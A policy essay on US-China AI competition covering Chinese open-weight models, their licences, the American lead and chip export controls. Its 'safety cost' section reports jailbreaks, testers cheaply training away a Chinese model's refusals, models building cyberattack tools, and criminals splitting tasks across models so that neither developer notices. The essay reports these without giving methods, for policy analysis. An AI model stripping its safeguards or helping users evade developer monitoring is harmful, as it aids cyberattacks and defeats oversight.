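Popularity has brought the developers little money. According to the committees, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Chan accepts that American companies have been "far more commercially successful" at earning revenue directly from their models. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million, and once the weights are public, any cloud company can sell access to the model. Dina (2026) reports in *China's open AI models may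 start charging, Goldman says* that developers could bring in revenue by charging cloud platforms for hosting the models.

The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee think the developers can bear these losses because the state helps them. State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute keep the prices low. The committees call open release "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They point out that China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy have written of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

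This is good evidence that Beijing wants the influence, but weaker evidence that companies release their models because Beijing wants them to. Liang had his own reasons in 2024, when High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but the success of open ones put pressure on the company, and it released its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, written before V4 came out, doubts that the state would ever spend the billions needed to subsidise open models, because officials care more about hardware.

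Meinhardt and colleagues judge that government support played a substantial part but was not the only cause, which fits these cases better than the committees' account does. The United States shares China's ambition. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) observe in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that both governments' AI plans call for open models, and Chan wants Washington to help pay for American ones.

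On dependence, the committee chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion removing from American networks. DoorDash's evidence is less alarming. The company said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch models for most of its other uses almost at once. A developer also can't take back a model that a customer has already downloaded. The customer depends on the developer only for the next version, which may come with different terms.

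Licence terms have already changed twice. DeepSeek's original licence for V3 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but a month later it released R1 with almost no restrictions. Alibaba similarly loosened its terms between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3. By November 2026, according to the committees, some new Chinese licences required large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### The safety cost

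Open release also makes a model's safeguards easier to defeat. Chan told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI, and others had found Chinese models worse than American ones at resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

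Better training could narrow that gap but would not solve the problem for open models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The House committees cite an assessment in which testers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, for an estimated $4,400. An American developer had reported in September 2026 that the same model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

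Chan proposes that the United States and China develop common safety protocols while they continue to compete. He worries about Beijing, but also about criminals and third countries, who could split a task between American and Chinese models so that neither company sees enough to become suspicious. He therefore suggests that Washington press Chinese laboratories to improve their safeguards, and that the two sides set up channels for sharing information, particularly about suspicious patterns of use. He expects this to be "a difficult uphill battle" because trust is so low.

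Sharing such information would help with models that companies run on their own servers, where they can see what customers ask. It would do little about a model that a criminal downloads and runs privately, because the developer can't see how it is used. To be useful for open models, a common protocol would have to include an agreement, before release, on what to test and which results should keep the weights private. Chan did not propose such an agreement, and it would limit the free distribution that he credits for much of China's success.

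### Whether the best models will stay open

Chinese officials have a similar worry. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argued in July that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models neared the frontier, because Beijing cannot control what people do with released weights. It cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, a commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute on 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download.

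Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie commentary on talent, expects otherwise. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that he thinks open source has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to give it up. Moonshot and Z.ai had both just released large open models, Z.ai a day after Anthropic cut off international access to its latest model. Both forecasts could be partly right if laboratories keep their best models private and still release slightly weaker ones, which would bring in users and please the government.

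When Fedasiuk wrote, DeepSeek's releases were evidence against his argument. V4 had come out in April 2026, and in July Chan could still say that anyone was free to download the company's latest model. On 4 December, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that DeepSeek was planning to limit its open releases, citing risks that included cyberattacks. Kommersant used "will" in one headline for the story and "may" in another, so the company may not have decided, though BFM.ru, a Russian business news site, treated the plan as settled a day later.

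If DeepSeek goes ahead, it will break the promise Liang made in 2024, and Fedasiuk will have been right about the company that did the most to make Chinese open models famous. DeepSeek could still publish its methods, and its researchers would keep much of the recognition that Liang thought they wanted. Developers who built on its models would have to keep using the old versions, pay for the new ones or switch to another lab's models.

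## The American lead and the case for chip export controls

Chan doesn't think any single measure can show whether the United States is ahead of China in AI. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?*, he said the idea of a race "flattens everything". American companies can have the best models while Chinese companies get more downloads, and a policy that protects one kind of lead may do nothing for another. Chip export controls restrict access to compute, so their value depends on how much the other kinds of lead depend on compute.

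### Several races

In a Brookings commentary of 9 March 2026, Chan argued that American companies are spending heavily on a race to AGI, while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration (putting AI into cars, phones, robots and other machines).

The American advantage is largest in compute. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, much more than Alibaba plans to invest over three years. In March, Chan cited a projection that total American spending on AI computing would pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. He puts the American lead in model performance at months. Chinese developers lead in the adoption of open models but earn much less from them.

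It is harder to judge who leads in robots and self-driving cars. In June, Chan said he expected faster innovation in China, which has the largest supply chain for robot parts and the most factories to put robots in. Working robots collect data that companies can use to train better ones. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Chan had told Congress in April that Waymo and Tesla were widely seen as the leaders in self-driving technology, and that American firms were building the best AI models for robots. China's lead is therefore in making the machines. Chan's view that this will produce better software too is a forecast, although his older argument about overlapping industries applies best here.

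### Whether Beijing wants AGI

Some people in Washington think the race to build AI that can improve itself matters more than any other. Chan describes their reasoning in *Does China care about AGI?* (February 2026). They think such a system might set off an "intelligence explosion" and that the first country to get there would upset the balance of power, so a lead of a few months could be decisive. Chan says this view became a key rationale for the chip controls.

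He finds little sign that Beijing thinks this way. China's 2017 AI plan mentions AGI once, in passing, and its recent "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, doesn't refer to it directly. He suggests that Chinese officials doubt whether current methods will lead to AGI soon, and see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They also seem to believe that China could catch up quickly if America got there first. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, has said that Chinese teams can rapidly copy an approach once someone has shown it works. Proponents of the American argument reject this, because a system that kept improving itself might pull further ahead of its imitators.

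Chan also argues that the Chinese term for AGI often means only "general-purpose AI". His evidence is mixed. A 2023 People's Daily article he quotes equates the term with "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as people do, which is close to the American meaning.

Chan puts more weight on what Beijing does. He wrote that a government sprinting towards AGI would have rushed to import Nvidia's H200 chips, taken control of the big technology companies' data centres and kept the best models secret. In February, Beijing was doing none of these things. The evidence on secrecy has since become less clear. China's Commerce Ministry has discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to restrict its releases. This is the kind of change Chan said to watch for, although a company holding back a model for fear of cyberattacks is different from a state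 hiding its technology.

In June, Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". The phrase describes Beijing better than it describes DeepSeek. In his February essay, Chan quotes Liang as saying "Our destination is AGI" and notes that the heads of Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have spoken of the same goal.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026, Chan told Congress that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by "several months or more". Two weeks later, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

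CAISI used the models' test results to estimate an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two scores. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

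The gap varied greatly from test to test, as these scores from CAISI show.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |

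DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. But DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list in advance and included tests that developers could not have seen. CAISI's figure is therefore the better guide to general ability, though CAISI is an American government body and has an interest in the answer.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. On 30 July, Chan said its release meant the gap was "much smaller than people had thought" and might be getting narrower. Many people had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match the American model Mythos, but Chan thought this might now be "around the corner".

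A week earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, had published less flattering results in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

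These results do not support the claim that the gap in hacking ability has narrowed dramatically. Chan's forecast about Mythos has been more accurate, since by September Z.ai's newest open model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building attack tools.

Other measurements suggest the gap has shrunk slowly. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models, including V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

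Percentages can make the gap look much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in a state-owned newspaper, reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap had fallen to about 3 percent, from 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May. The article also gives Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent for March, when Bloomberg's was still around 9 percent or higher, so the two clearly measure different things. A small percentage can also hide a long delay, since V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but was 34 points behind at rewriting programs.

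Even an accurate estimate of how many months Chinese models are behind doesn't show how Chinese laboratories keep up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation and other means. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. The distinction also matters for export controls because they can only take away what China gets from outside.

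### Why DeepSeek was weak evidence against the controls

R1's release is weak evidence that the controls failed, because a gap in the original rules let Chinese companies legally buy powerful Nvidia chips for about seven months in 2023. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for China that kept the high processing power but had slower connections, and released it in March 2023. Washington closed the gap that October.

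DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that the early export rules had allowed. A very good team's success with these chips is evidence that those rules were badly drawn, but much weaker evidence about whether a complete ban would work. Chips also last for years, so the later, stricter rules could do little until Chinese companies needed more or better chips than they already had.

After DeepSeek's success, researchers at RAND argued that compute still determines how much AI a country can deploy. Every answer a model gives uses compute, so a country with more chips can serve more people and run more AI agents than a rival with equally efficient models. By contrast, a January 2025 Brookings commentary, not by Chan, argued that US chip export controls might accelerate China's progress by forcing its companies to find other ways to advance.

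### Chan's position

Chan's detailed position dates from April 2026, more than a year after R1, and draws on each reading. He agrees with RAND that compute matters and that the controls limit China's access to it. In June he said the controls were making it harder for Chinese laboratories to train models on the same scale as American ones. But he also thinks they have pushed China to build its own chip industry. He told Congress that they can slow China in the near term but "are unlikely to halt" its progress in the long run.

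Chan told Congress that Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and that Huawei accounted for about half of those sales. Nvidia had held 90 percent or more of the market before 2023. He said Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips. Citing the newspaper Nikkei, he also said that Chinese manufacturers aimed to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts many chips. The industry usually counts wafers by the month, so the unit may be wrong.

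Manufacturing is the main bottleneck. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines and print each fine pattern in several passes, which leaves fewer working chips per wafer and makes each chip more expensive. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

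Chan doubts that Huawei's individual chips will ever match Nvidia's. Huawei instead connects many of them into one system, which gives strong performance but uses more electricity. China can supply that electricity more easily than most countries because it is adding power stations so quickly. In June, he said the question was whether China could make chips that were "good enough", especially for inference.

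Chinese chips reached a 41 percent share partly because American rules kept Nvidia's best products out of the market, so the figure doesn't show that they can compete with those products. It also measures sales inside China and leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

It is also hard to say how much of the effort the controls caused. China founded its largest chipmaker, SMIC, in 2000 and in 2014 set a goal of leading the whole industry. Chan says American restrictions, beginning with those on Huawei in Trump's first term, turned a long-standing ambition into an urgent one. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official who appeared with him in June, asked whether Washington had created a self-fulfilling prophecy and added that "we may never know".

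The H200 case suggests that the change will last. After Washington began allowing sales of the chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, so by 2026 Beijing was causing some of the shortage itself. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in April that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. If Beijing turns away better chips for the sake of self-reliance, lifting the controls now would probably not bring back China's old dependence on Nvidia.

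### The evidence since DeepSeek

Supporters of the controls also have evidence. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* argues that without the controls, China might well have been the first to build a cluster of a million AI chips. It quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the "most severe problem". David Feith writes in a piece published by the Hudson Institute that leaders at Alibaba and DeepSeek have made similar complaints. Liang, who had already blamed the chip bans in 2024, reportedly said in 2026 that compute was what separated China from the United States. Executives whose models are behind have reason to blame a shortage, but they are also well placed to know what their companies lack.

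Kimi K3 has become the most disputed case. In July, Chan cited it as an example of the large models that many people outside China had not expected anyone to train on Chinese hardware. But the White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Chris McGuire, who reports this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology to keep its lag at six to eight months.

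McGuire's conclusion and Chan's market figures can both be right, because Chinese chips may be gaining customers at home while the most demanding training moves to Nvidia chips abroad. K3 also supports RAND's point about deployment. It is free to download, but it is too large for an ordinary computer and needs advanced chips, almost all of them American. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens to use K3 on its service, which is more than some versions of the leading American models cost.

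DeepSeek's V4 reportedly uses Huawei chips, but the significance depends on whether they are used to train the model or only to run it. If DeepSeek only runs the finished model on them, that would support Chan's view that Chinese chips can be good enough for inference, and it would ease the shortage that RAND emphasised. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, so a frontier model trained entirely on Huawei chips would be much stronger evidence that the controls were becoming less effective.

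A better test of the controls may be coming. In late November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that new American chip restrictions threatened further delays for Chinese developers. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. The next day, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, which would be only slightly longer than several estimates of the existing gap. Moonshot's forecast is more striking because it suggests that one of China's best laboratories still depends heavily on computing power that Washington may be able to cut off.

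### What Chan would have Washington do

Chan would keep the controls but use them selectively. He supports restrictions on cutting-edge chips, advanced chipmaking equipment and sales to companies linked to the Chinese military. In June he said the United States should keep its lead in some narrow areas, such as cyber capabilities. But he wants most of the effort to go into strengthening American AI.

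Others want more pressure. McGuire argues that Washington can't fully stop distillation, so it should cut Chinese laboratories off from the American compute they need for the rest of their training. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, criticises the Trump administration for relaxing chip controls and giving up long-term advantage for short-term stability. Chan's April proposals are weakest on this point because they include no measure against smuggling or overseas computing, though he named both among the likely reasons why Chinese laboratories had kept up. If the White House is right about K3, tighter enforcement could achieve a good deal without a new ban.

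Chan's domestic proposals begin with energy. American data centres will need about 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double their 2024 demand and roughly 9 percent of the national total. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80 percent of that was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum, but China is still expanding its supply much faster than the United States. He wants faster permits, more resources for connecting new power plants to the grid, and a better supply of transformers and transmission equipment.

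Chan also wants a national programme to give university researchers large-scale compute. Companies tend to favour work that pays off soon and have become more secretive about it, while academics can't afford the chips for longer-term research. He calls existing federal support fragmented.

He suggested grants, subsidised compute or other incentives for American developers of open models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, which take a much harder line on China, came to a similar view in November. They found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, and their first recommendation was to build one.

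This proposal partly conflicts with the controls, because Chinese laboratories could also download a strong American open model. They could study it, adapt it and train their own models on its answers without fraudulent accounts. They would gain little if American companies kept their best models closed, as Chan seems to expect when he speaks of open models "alongside proprietary ones". But a model too weak to help Chinese laboratories might also be too weak to win back the developers who now use Chinese ones.
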